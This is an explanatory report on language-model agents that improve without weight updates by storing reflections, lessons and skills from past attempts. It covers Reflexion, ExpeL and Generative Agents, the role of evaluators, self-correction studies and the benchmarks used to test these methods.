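# Agents that learn from stored reflections on their own past attempts

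## How an agent can learn without changing its weights

Some language-model agents get better at their tasks without retraining. They write notes or code based on earlier attempts, store them outside the model, and read them before later attempts.

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that uses tools or acts in an environment over several steps to complete a task. The model writes an action, such as "open drawer 2" or a line of code. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next action based on that result. The full record of one attempt, including its actions, observations and intermediate reasoning, is called a trajectory.

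A model's output depends on its weights and its context window. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, which here consists of the instructions, the task and the trajectory so far. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which proposes a memory system of the kind this report covers, notes that most agents run on frozen weights, which don't change after training, because constantly updating them is costly and complex. An attempt therefore doesn't change the model, and the next session starts with a new context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, starts this way.

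### Why an agent without memory repeats its mistakes

The standard agent without memory is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompts a frozen model. At step i the model receives the context cᵢ = (o₁, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, oᵢ), where each o is an observation and each a an action, and picks aᵢ. The novelty was to let the model also write "thoughts", pieces of reasoning that don't affect the environment but are added to the context and so shape later actions. The prompt contains one to six fixed worked examples written by people. The agent often failed by repeating the same thoughts and actions. In a sample of failed attempts at questions that require several Wikipedia passages, the researchers attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, a category that includes these loops.

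An agent will almost inevitably repeat its mistakes if neither its weights nor its input changes. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) observed this in *ALFWorld*, a text game of household chores. A failed action returns no useful information, so an agent that always picks its likeliest action tends to pick the same wrong one again. Some randomness in the choice of words helps, but only to a limited extent. In *Reflexion*, a method for reflecting on failed attempts, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let memoryless agents retry the Wikipedia questions they had got wrong, with randomness switched on, and the agents solved none of them. On ALFWorld, the memoryless agent improved with retries until about the sixth or seventh, then stalled. Some of the improvement that might be credited to memory therefore comes from retrying alone.

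A longer context window may not solve this problem either. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* describes agents that ran a command, saw it fail and soon tried a nearly identical one, sometimes while the failure was still in the context window.

### Act, evaluate, write, retrieve

The alternative is to carry something over from one attempt to the next, in a loop of four steps. The agent acts and produces a trajectory. An evaluator judges the attempt; it may be the environment, a set of tests, a fixed rule or a language model. The agent writes something about the attempt into its experience memory, the external store that it reads from and adds to across tasks. Before the next attempt, retrieval chooses which stored items to place in the context window. In symbols:

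τₜ ∼ π_θ(· | xₜ, R(xₜ, Mₜ₋₁))

rₜ = E(τₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ, rₜ)

Here t counts attempts, and xₜ is the task at attempt t, which may be the previous task again or a new one. Mₜ₋₁ is the content of the memory after the previous attempt, and M₀ is usually empty. R is the retrieval rule, which uses the task to select items from memory that fit in the context window. π is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible trajectory given the task and the retrieved items, and θ stands for the weights. The dot is a placeholder for any trajectory, and ∼ means that the trajectory τₜ is drawn at random according to those probabilities. E is the evaluator and rₜ is its judgement, which can be a pass or fail, a score or a written verdict. U is the update rule, which adds, merges or deletes memory entries. θ has no index t because the weights are frozen, meaning they stay the same across attempts.

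*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes nearly the same loop, but uses τ for the task and e for the trajectory, and adds a budget B that limits how much the agent may retrieve.

It can seem odd that behaviour changes when the model does not. *Memento-Skills* gives a formula that removes the puzzle:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over all cases c in M

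p(a | s, c) is the probability that the frozen model takes action a in situation s when given the stored case c, and μ(c | s, M) is the probability that retrieval picks that case from memory M. Suppose the memory holds two cases, retrieval picks each half the time, and the model takes the right action with probability 0.9 when given the first and 0.1 when given the second. The agent is then right half the time. Deleting the second case raises this to 90% without changing p.

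Each step can introduce its own kind of error. In the act step, the agent may choose badly, but it may also ignore or misread the retrieved text. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering the retrieved text in four memory systems. Emptying the stored trajectories, or swapping in unrelated ones, sharply lowered success on most tasks. Replacing distilled advice with irrelevant text, or even with strings of symbols, often made almost no difference. In the one system that supplies only distilled advice, removing the advice lowered success on web tasks, but scrambling it mostly did not. So a rise in success after lessons are added is weak evidence that the agent follows them.

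An evaluator can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one. ALFWorld signals only that a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues needed another way to decide when an attempt was failing. One of their evaluators was a simple rule that counts an attempt as a failure if the agent repeats the same action and gets the same response for more than three rounds, or takes more than 30 actions in all. This rule fails a slow attempt even if it is on the right track. A language model used as the evaluator has a different weakness. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), reports that self-correction gets worse when the source of the critique shares the blind spots of the model it criticises. The formula also makes evaluation look slightly easier than it is, because E sees only the trajectory. A verifier, meaning an evaluator that checks the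 real outcome independently of the agent's own opinion, has to inspect what the attempt left behind, e.g., whether the order is in the shop's database.

The write step can fail even when the verdict is right. A failed test shows that something broke, but the model still has to work out what. It may pick the wrong cause, which Tayal and colleagues name as the main failure where agents receive accurate output from tools. It may also draw too broad a rule from one case, and the next task may not meet the conditions under which the rule held.

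Finally, retrieval can miss the relevant item or return an outdated one. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, cites an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected memory entries before seeing the task, and only six of them. In the 154 cases where a puzzle recurred and the right rule was available, the agent received that rule 40 times, or about 26%.

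### Trajectories, lessons and skills

Memory can hold raw trajectories, lessons or skills, and most systems favour one or two of these. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen searches five cabinets for a mug and then finds it in the sink. The raw trajectory is the whole log, including the searches of the wrong cabinets. A lesson is a rule, summary or piece of advice distilled from one or more trajectories, such as "look in the sink before the cabinets". A skill is a reusable procedure, written as code or as step-by-step instructions, such as a function that searches a room in a fixed order and stops when it finds the object. A reflection is the text an agent writes after an attempt about what went wrong or right and what to do next time. It becomes a lesson once the agent stores it for reuse. Surveys often use psychologists' terms for the same division, and Tayal and colleagues call the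 three kinds episodic, semantic and procedural memory.

In the mug example, the log is accurate but long, and most of it concerns one kitchen. The lesson is short and easy to retrieve, but it relies on the model's judgment that the sink mattered and that other kitchens are similar. Wang and colleagues stress this drawback of distilling, since every compression involves a guess about when the pattern holds.

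Keeping only the logs does not avoid the problem. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that long records take a lot of computation to search and reason over. It also notes that agents tend to follow a successful trajectory closely, so a small change in circumstances can cause errors. Some systems store an intermediate form. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, describes one that extracts workflows (ordered sequences of actions) from successful web-browsing attempts and uses the closest match as a template. A workflow counts as a skill under the definitions above, even though it need not be run as code.

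### Training, revision and user profiles

Fine-tuning also uses experience to improve performance, but it trains the model further on selected examples, which changes θ. This change affects every later use of the model. A person can, at least in principle, read a bad lesson in external memory and delete it, but no one can do that with a single lesson stored in the weights.

Revising an answer within one session changes neither the weights nor any lasting store. Tayal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that has to fix a reported bug. Within one attempt, the agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Fine-tuning happens if its developers later collect such attempts and train the model on them. The loop with memory is between these two cases, because the agent stores what it learned from the bug and reads it back when it meets another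 one.

OpenAI's developer guide *Context Engineering for Personalization* shows how to build an agent that keeps a profile of its user and notes from earlier conversations. A stored preference for aisle seats helps the agent serve that person, but it doesn't show which ways of doing the task succeed. Business Standard's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* similarly distinguishes ordinary AI memory from the reuse of past work.

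These categories overlap. *From Storage to Experience* describes systems that treat written experience as a cache and periodically train it into the weights, and a single product often stores both preferences and working lessons. Claude Code, for instance, writes notes for itself based on its user's corrections and preferences. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can carry recurring workflows and known pitfalls from one thread into later ones, according to OpenAI's *Memories*, though users have to turn the feature on. OpenAI also offers developers a toolkit with a ready-made version of the update rule U, in which one stage condenses each conversation into notes and a second agent extracts patterns from the notes into a file named MEMORY.md. The developer's guide above describes personal agents that also write notes during a run, mainly about the user.

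### Where researchers test the loop

Six test environments supply most of the evidence on whether such memory helps:

- ALFWorld poses household chores in text, such as heating an object and putting it in its place. It has six types of task, and Shridhar and colleagues set aside 134 test tasks in rooms that the training tasks never use.
- WebShop, from Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests; the score reflects how well the purchase matches the requested features, options and price.
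- WebArena, from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, has 812 tasks on working replicas of a shop, a forum, a code-sharing site and a content-management system.
- AppWorld, from Trivedi, Khot and colleagues (2024), in *AppWorld*, asks the agent to write code that operates nine everyday apps, in 750 tasks, and its tests also catch damage the agent did along the way.
- ScienceWorld, from Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, turns elementary-school science into 30 text-based tasks, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity.
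- τ²-bench, from Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company; in the telephone tasks the simulated customer can act too, e.g., by turning off airplane mode. (The τ in the name has nothing to do with trajectories.)

All six automatically score attempts, mostly by checking the resulting state of the simulated world. WebArena uses a language model to compare free-form answers with a reference answer. Researchers can therefore let an agent fill its memory on one set of tasks and then test it on held-out tasks.

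Lorica advises comparing an agent that has memory with an identical agent whose memory is wiped between tasks. Research papers usually use ReAct as this baseline, and its score depends heavily on the underlying model. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues ran ReAct on held-out ALFWorld tasks with three models. It solved 29.3% with Llama-4-Scout and 72.7% with Gemma-4-31B-it, a gap of 43 points. The largest gain from any memory design on ALFWorld in the same experiments was about 26 points, so it is hard to judge a memory design by its success rate without knowing what the same model scored without it.

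*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and finds little benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. If that is right, ReAct, the memoryless baseline, already relies on a small store of human-written trajectories, and an agent that writes its own has to improve on those.

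## Reflecting on a failed attempt and trying the same task again

In the simplest use of the loop, an agent fails at a task, writes down what went wrong, and tries the same task again with its notes. Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known method of this kind. Its results are old by the field's standards, since they come from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they are still useful because the researchers also removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered.

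### The steps of Reflexion

Reflexion divides the work among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The actor and the self-reflection model are both language models. The process runs as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task with any stored reflections in its context window. On the first attempt there are none.
2. The evaluator judges the trajectory. If it accepts the attempt, the process ends.
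3. Otherwise, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the judgement and the earlier reflections, and writes a few sentences about what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The software adds this reflection to memory, resets the environment and returns to step 1.

In symbols, with the same task x at every attempt:

sₜ = F(τₜ, rₜ, Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = the last Ω reflections in (Mₜ₋₁, sₜ)

F is the self-reflection model, sₜ is the reflection it writes after attempt t, and Ω is the maximum number of reflections the memory can hold. Ω was one for programming and three for ALFWorld and HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia passages. All stored reflections go into the context window, so the agent can't select the wrong ones.

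The evaluator depends on the task. For ALFWorld, the researchers used either a language model or the simple rule described earlier about loops and long attempts. For HotpotQA, they compared each answer with the correct one. For programming, the agent wrote up to six unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare the result with an expected output.

### Verbal reinforcement and the "semantic gradient"

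Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making actions that led to high scores more likely. In one common form, training moves the weights θ in the direction in which the expected score J rises fastest. This direction is the gradient, ∇J:

θ ← θ + α · ∇J(θ)

∇J(θ) = the average, over trajectories τ, of r(τ) · Σᵢ ∇ log π_θ(aᵢ | cᵢ)

Here α is the size of the step, r(τ) is the score of a trajectory, and π_θ(aᵢ | cᵢ) is the probability of action aᵢ in context cᵢ. The same score weights every action in the trajectory, including the useless ones. Training needs many trajectories to distinguish the useful actions, because a single score doesn't show which actions produced it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

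A reflection is supposed to solve this problem in one step by naming the action that went wrong and proposing another. Shinn and colleagues call it a "semantic" gradient signal because it gives the agent a direction in which to improve. They treat the memory as part of the policy, along with the weights, so a new reflection changes the policy even though the weights stay fixed. They call the whole process "verbal reinforcement."

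The analogy with reinforcement learning is loose. A gradient is a derivative computed from the scores, while a reflection is the model's guess about what caused a failure. That guess can be wrong even when the score is right, and it then points the agent in the wrong direction. Reflexion also lacks the averaging over many attempts that cancels such errors in ordinary training, and it has no step size to limit how much one bad reflection changes the agent's behavior. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success and can get stuck on a mediocre strategy. Unlike a change to the weights, a reflection also drops out of memory after at most three more failures.

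The term has since broadened. Tayal and colleagues credit it to the Reflexion paper but use it for any method in which verbal feedback shapes an agent, including methods that use the feedback to train the agent's weights.

### The mug and the desk lamp

In an ALFWorld task from the appendix to the Reflexion paper, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It planned to find a mug and then a lamp. It searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, which held both. It took the mug and began searching for a lamp, starting with desk 1. The command to go there did nothing, presumably because the agent was already there. It moved on to desk 2, where the environment listed an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils, but no lamp. The agent wrote that it had now found a desk lamp. It then tried twice to use the lamp and failed.

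In its reflection, the agent attributed the failure to the order of its search and said it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there, find the lamp and then look for the mug. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, restated its old plan of mug first and lamp second, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

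Shinn and colleagues accept the reflection's diagnosis and describe the failure as inefficient planning, but the transcript doesn't support this. The mug and the lamp were on the same desk, so the order in which the agent looked for them didn't matter. The agent overlooked a lamp that the environment had just listed, then acted as if there were one on desk 2. The reflection seems to have helped on the second attempt by giving the lamp's location, which appears there almost in passing, rather than by its advice about the order. Going to desk 1 could count as finding the lamp first, but the agent's own plan still put the mug first. One transcript isn't enough to be sure. A better test would give one agent only the sentence about the location and another only the advice about the order.

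A HotpotQA example in the same appendix is harder to explain away. The agent had to find which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* made an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* famous. It looked up the film and got a cast list that included Sam Kelly. It then looked up Gorden Kaye, who isn't on that list, and answered with Kaye's role, which was wrong. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, the search that had produced the wrong answer. On the retry, it searched for Sam Kelly instead and succeeded.

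In both cases the agent succeeded after writing a poor diagnosis, so success on a retry doesn't show that the reflection was correct. Knowing where a lamp is also doesn't help in any other room. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more generally that learning only from failures helps agents complete some of the tasks they failed but rarely helps on unseen ones.

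### What Reflexion achieved in 2023

On ALFWorld, the agent with reflections solved 130 of 134 tasks over a first attempt and up to 12 rounds of learning, about 22 percentage points more than a ReAct agent that got the same restarts but wrote no reflections. A task counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, so this figure isn't comparable with scores from a single attempt. The largest jump came between the first and second attempts. Shinn and colleagues attribute the gains to the agent's ability to spot an early mistake in a long trajectory and to search a room thoroughly over several attempts. The second explanation fits the mug example, since searching over several attempts depends on remembering where things are.

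On 100 HotpotQA questions, reflection raised a GPT-4 agent's score from 39% to 51% when the agent could search Wikipedia. When the researchers instead supplied the relevant passages, so that the model only had to reason, reflection raised GPT-4's score from 68% to 80%.

The programming results compare Reflexion with GPT-4 writing a single program per problem. The researchers used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, both in Python and translated into Rust. The last two columns show how reliable the agent's own tests were.

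| Problems | GPT-4, one program | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed the agent's tests | Correct, among programs that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

The paper's best-known result is 91.0% on HumanEval, but the comparison with the baseline is uneven because the baseline wrote one program, while Reflexion wrote tests, ran them, reflected and could submit a later version.

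Two other experiments showed no gain. With StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, the score on HumanEval in Python was 26% with or without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues tried 100 shopping requests and stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving. Its reflections weren't helpful either. They think this is because a shop's search engine handles ambiguous queries badly, so the agent has to try very different searches, whereas ALFWorld lists what is in view and Wikipedia search works even with imprecise queries.

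Vague feedback may also have contributed. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) reanalysed the old logs. They found that reflections mostly repeated earlier ones almost word for word in 82% of the WebShop cases they examined, compared with 17% in HumanEval, where unit tests show what failed.

### Why the evaluator matters most

The evaluator decides which attempts the agent revises. If it accepts a wrong attempt, the agent stops and never reflects on the error. If it rejects a correct attempt, the agent has to explain a failure that didn't happen and may then replace the correct answer with a wrong one.

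The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate for a single retry. Let a be the share of first attempts that are correct, q the chance that a retry fixes a wrong attempt, and b the chance that a retry breaks a correct one. Let m be the share of wrong attempts that the evaluator accepts, and h the share of correct attempts that it rejects. Accuracy after the retry is then:

a′ = a · (1 − h·b) + (1 − a) · (1 − m) · q

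Suppose a model gets 80% of tasks right at first, then fixes 30% of the wrong answers it revises and breaks 10% of the right ones it revises. A perfect evaluator flags every wrong answer and no right ones (m = 0, h = 0), so accuracy rises to 86%. Without an evaluator, the model revises every answer (m = 0, h = 1), and accuracy falls to 78%. The model and its reflections are equally good in both cases, so the difference comes from the evaluator.

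Shinn and colleagues tested the effects of reflection and of running tests on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. When the agent reflected but had no tests, it solved 52%. When it ran tests but wrote no reflections, it solved 60%, the same as the baseline. With both, it solved 68%. According to the researchers, the agent did worse without tests because it couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it had to go through every round of revision and made harmful edits.

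So tests and reflection helped only when the agent used both. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the experiment is better evidence for this pattern than for the exact numbers.

On MBPP in Python, 16.3% of the programs that passed all of the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval in Python. Shinn and colleagues blame this for the drop in accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was also 16% on MBPP in Rust, where Reflexion gained 4.5 points. Rust may simply have had more room to improve. If the rates in the table apply to the final submissions, accuracy on MBPP in Python is a weighted average of 84% for programs that passed their tests and 59% for programs that failed them, so it can't exceed 84% with tests of this quality. GPT-4 was already at 80.1% in Python but only at 70.9% in Rust, so tests with a similar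 error rate left more to gain in Rust.

False alarms were also common. On MBPP in Python, 59% of the programs that failed the agent's tests were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider this the lesser problem because the agent can notice that a test is wrong and leave its program unchanged, but a false pass ends the process.

In the HotpotQA experiments, the evaluator had access to the correct answers, so the agent never revised a correct answer. Being told that an answer was wrong also gave the agent information about the right one. For example, one question in the appendix asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The agent answered Doherty and was told that this was incorrect, which left only Craig. On its second attempt, the agent wrote that each man had been in seven bands, but concluded that Craig had been in more and got the question right.

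### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known criticism of such results. They name Reflexion among the methods whose reported gains rely on labels giving the correct answers. They argue that someone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask the model. The more useful question is whether a model can improve an answer using only its own judgement, which they call intrinsic self-correction.

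In the experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. One version stopped the process once the answer matched the correct one, while the other let the model decide whether to keep its answer. The tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems; CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge; and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion paper, this time without access to Wikipedia.

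| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with labels | Revised twice, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with labels and fell without them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. By the formula above, revision without an evaluator helps only if (1 − a)·q is greater than a·b, which is harder for accurate models to achieve. A model that is right 95% of the time must be more than 19 times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to break a given correct one.

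Huang and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that a fair baseline should use as many model calls as the method being tested. A model that answers, reviews and revises uses three calls for one round and five for two. One baseline that can match this is self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. They compared it with a related method, in which copies of a model debate each other. On GSM8K, debate reached 83.0% with nine responses, and self-consistency reached 88.2% with the same number.

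The second objection is that a review prompt sometimes contains instructions that the first prompt should have included. In an earlier study of self-correction, the task was to write a text using a long list of words, but the first prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues stated this requirement in the first prompt, the first answer covered 81.8% of the words, more than the earlier method had reached after revision. Self-correction then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

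Among Reflexion's results, these objections are strongest for HotpotQA, although the labels alone can't explain the gain there. The memoryless agents also retried only the questions that the labels marked as wrong, and they solved none of them. But those agents weren't told their previous answers, so they couldn't rule them out. Shinn and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, with an agent that sees its previous trajectory but writes no reflection. Reflection added eight points to what the trajectory alone achieved on 100 questions, which is modest evidence in Reflexion's favour.

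This objection has a good answer for ALFWorld and programming, where the agent learns something from the attempt that it couldn't have known beforehand. For example, it finds that the lamp is on desk 1, or it runs a program and sees what it returns. Huang and colleagues accept this kind of feedback, and recommend using unit tests, code execution, search engines and calculators where they are available. Their claim is narrower than their title suggests, and it doesn't conflict with an agent learning from a real environment.

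Self-written tests are an intermediate case because the interpreter that runs the program supplies the actual output, but the model supplies the expected one. If the model has misunderstood the problem, it may make the same mistake in both the program and the test, and the test will pass. ALFWorld's success signal doesn't have this weakness, but agents working outside a simulation often lack such a signal. The objection about extra compute still applies to the HumanEval comparison, but less to ALFWorld, where the baseline got its own restarts.

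### Newer models

Many newer models reason at length before answering and often check their work as they go. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether this makes intrinsic self-correction easier, and the results depend mostly on how easy the answer is to check.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined how eight open-weight reasoning models solved maths problems. They counted everything a model wrote after first reaching an answer as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a correct one. The reflections made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the generated text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. This small gain is more informative than the 90% figure, which includes cases where the model confirmed a correct answer.

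These models at least did not make their answers worse on average, unlike the older models that Huang and colleagues tested. But the experiments differ in that a model continuing its own reasoning can leave its answer unchanged, whereas an explicit request to find problems may imply that there are some.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave newer models an explicit second pass and found clear gains on some tasks. The largest were on Boolean satisfiability, where the model has to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds, and checking a solution is easier than finding one. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Across the five models, revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of all cases.

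Results were weaker where answers are harder to check. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer in 12.75% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 13.25%, so its score fell slightly. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score dropped from 0.990 to 0.889. Most other models improved at least slightly on most tasks.

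Stav and colleagues therefore give good evidence against the blanket claim that models can't correct themselves without outside feedback. Their result also fits Huang and colleagues' explanation, since a model that can reliably check an answer in effect has its own good evaluator. But the study has no baseline with the same number of model calls, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

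*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has a model write its reasoning as separate steps, so that it can identify the faulty one and try another path from there. Correction improved results by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning when the model had a perfect verifier, and still produced a net gain without one.

External feedback may not be enough if the model can't work out why its attempt failed. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed an intuitive but wrong answer and a single correct one, and it couldn't copy a published item from the test. Three language models judged the questions. Each model then learned which of its questions had failed, explained why, wrote advice for itself and tried again,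 much as in Reflexion.

The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But 85.4% of failed retries had the same type of fault as before, compared with 74.7% if the faults had been drawn at random from those observed. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads on the mistaken grounds that it wasn't part of the test, then gave the same reason after reflecting and chose the riddle again. Retrying without advice did about as well as two of the three styles of reflection, and the third recovered roughly one more question. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others.

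Much of the improvement probably came from trying again. The judges are a weak point of the study because they agreed only moderately with human raters. The task is also unusually open-ended, and the verdict gave less information about the fault than a failing unit test would.

A wrong diagnosis can even be worse than none. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which tested older models, gave each model its own guess about where its error lay. The share of errors that GPT-3.5 then corrected fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and the share for a Claude model fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. A convincing explanation is also not good evidence that a model has overcome an error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared six frontier models' explanations of their mistakes with their answers in separate sessions, and found that the two do not always agree.

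## Carrying lessons from past tasks to new ones

A Reflexion agent writes notes for a task it is about to retry, and reads all of them before it starts. A lesson meant for other tasks must leave out the details specific to one attempt and keep those that will matter again. The agent also needs a way to find that lesson among the many others in its store.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up last month's spending in a payment app. The app lists transactions 20 at a time, but the agent reads only the first 20 and reports a total that is too low. It could learn that the app returns 20 results per page and that it should keep requesting pages until one comes back empty. A few weeks later, the user asks how many of the songs in a music app they have never played. The music app also returns its results in pages, so the lesson applies, but the two requests share few words and the page size may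 differ. Whether the agent benefits depends on how it extracts, stores and retrieves the lesson.

### Generative Agents: scoring memories and building on them

Most memories that rely on retrieval still use a formula from a simulated town, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled the town with 25 characters, each run by GPT-3.5. Every character has a memory stream, a time-stamped list of what it has noticed, done and planned. The list is too long to read before every decision, so the software scores each entry and passes on the highest-scoring ones that fit in the context window:

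score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the entry. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the entry enters the stream. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance measures how similar the entry is to the current situation by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The software rescales all three scores to a range from 0 to 1, and Park and colleagues set every weight α to 1.

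The lesson about pages would rank low under this formula. Suppose it scores 0.2 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.5 for relevance, a total of 0.8. Last night's conversation about the user's favourite band might score 1, 0.5 and 0.6, a total of 2.1, and would rank first. The importance ratings suit a character's life, where a break-up should outweigh a trip to the shops. A technical detail about an app sounds as mundane as brushing teeth, even if the next task depends on it. And since recency is measured from the last retrieval, an entry that the agent passes over once becomes less likely to be retrieved the next time.

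Agents that store only raw entries also don't generalise. When the character Klaus is asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, he picks Wolfgang, a neighbour he meets often but only in passing. Park and colleagues therefore added reflections, their term for any higher-level conclusion, whether or not something went wrong. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the model reads the latest 100 entries and names three questions those entries could answer. The software retrieves entries for each question, and the model writes insights, citing the entries that support them.

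These insights go back into the same stream with pointers to their evidence, and later reflections can cite them. They form a tree, with observations such as Klaus reading about gentrification at the bottom and the conclusion that he is dedicated to research at the top. With reflections, Klaus chooses Maria, who shares his interest in research. A person can follow the pointers from a conclusion back to what the character saw, but if an inference low in the tree is wrong, whatever the model builds on it rests on that error.

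To test the design, Park and colleagues had 100 people rank the characters' interview answers by how believable they were. On a scale similar to chess ratings, the full design scored 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflections and 21.2 with no memory. Paid human writers who answered in character scored 23.0. This is decent evidence that reflection makes characters more convincing, but not that it helps an agent complete tasks, since the town has no tests to pass and no evaluator.

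Retrieval could also return only part of what a character needed. When asked about a Valentine's Day party, one character wasn't sure there was one but knew what he had to discuss with the host there. The software had retrieved his plan for the party but not the conversation in which he had heard about it.

### ExpeL: insights that the model votes on

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to tasks with a clear outcome. Its agent first attempts a set of training tasks with Reflexion and saves every trajectory, so for many tasks it has both a failed and a successful attempt.

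In the second stage, GPT-4 reads either one such pair or a batch of successes from different tasks, along with the current list of insights. It then edits the list with four operations:

- ADD puts a new insight on the list with an importance count of two.
- EDIT rewrites an insight and raises its count by one.
- UPVOTE endorses an insight and also raises its count by one.
- DOWNVOTE lowers the count by one, and the software deletes an insight whose count reaches zero.

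The agent gets one attempt at a new task. Its context window contains the whole list of insights and the successful trajectories from the most similar past tasks.

Comparing a failed attempt with a successful retry is a good way to find the lesson about pages. Every request in the failed log worked, so nothing in that log alone looks like an error, but the comparison shows that pages are missing. Because the prompt asks for general rules, the new insight would probably be something like "make sure you have seen all the results before calculating", without the page size or the form of the request. Only the successful trajectory contains those details, and the software may not retrieve it for a question about songs. The agent will still see the insight because it reads the full list, though that only works while the list is short.

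The votes record how often GPT-4 agreed with an insight, not whether the insight raised the success rate. An insight that matters in only a few tasks also has few chances to earn an upvote. Testing directly whether each insight helps would be stricter, but *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that improvement on the target task alone is an unreliable reason to store one.

With GPT-3.5 as the acting model, ExpeL succeeded on 39% of held-out HotpotQA tasks, compared with 28% for ReAct, and on 59% of held-out ALFWorld tasks, compared with 40%. Its first attempt on ALFWorld also beat Reflexion, which reached 54% with three retries. Insights from HotpotQA also helped on a different kind of task. After GPT-4 adapted them using a few examples, they raised accuracy on FEVER, a fact-checking test that also uses Wikipedia, from 63% to 70%.

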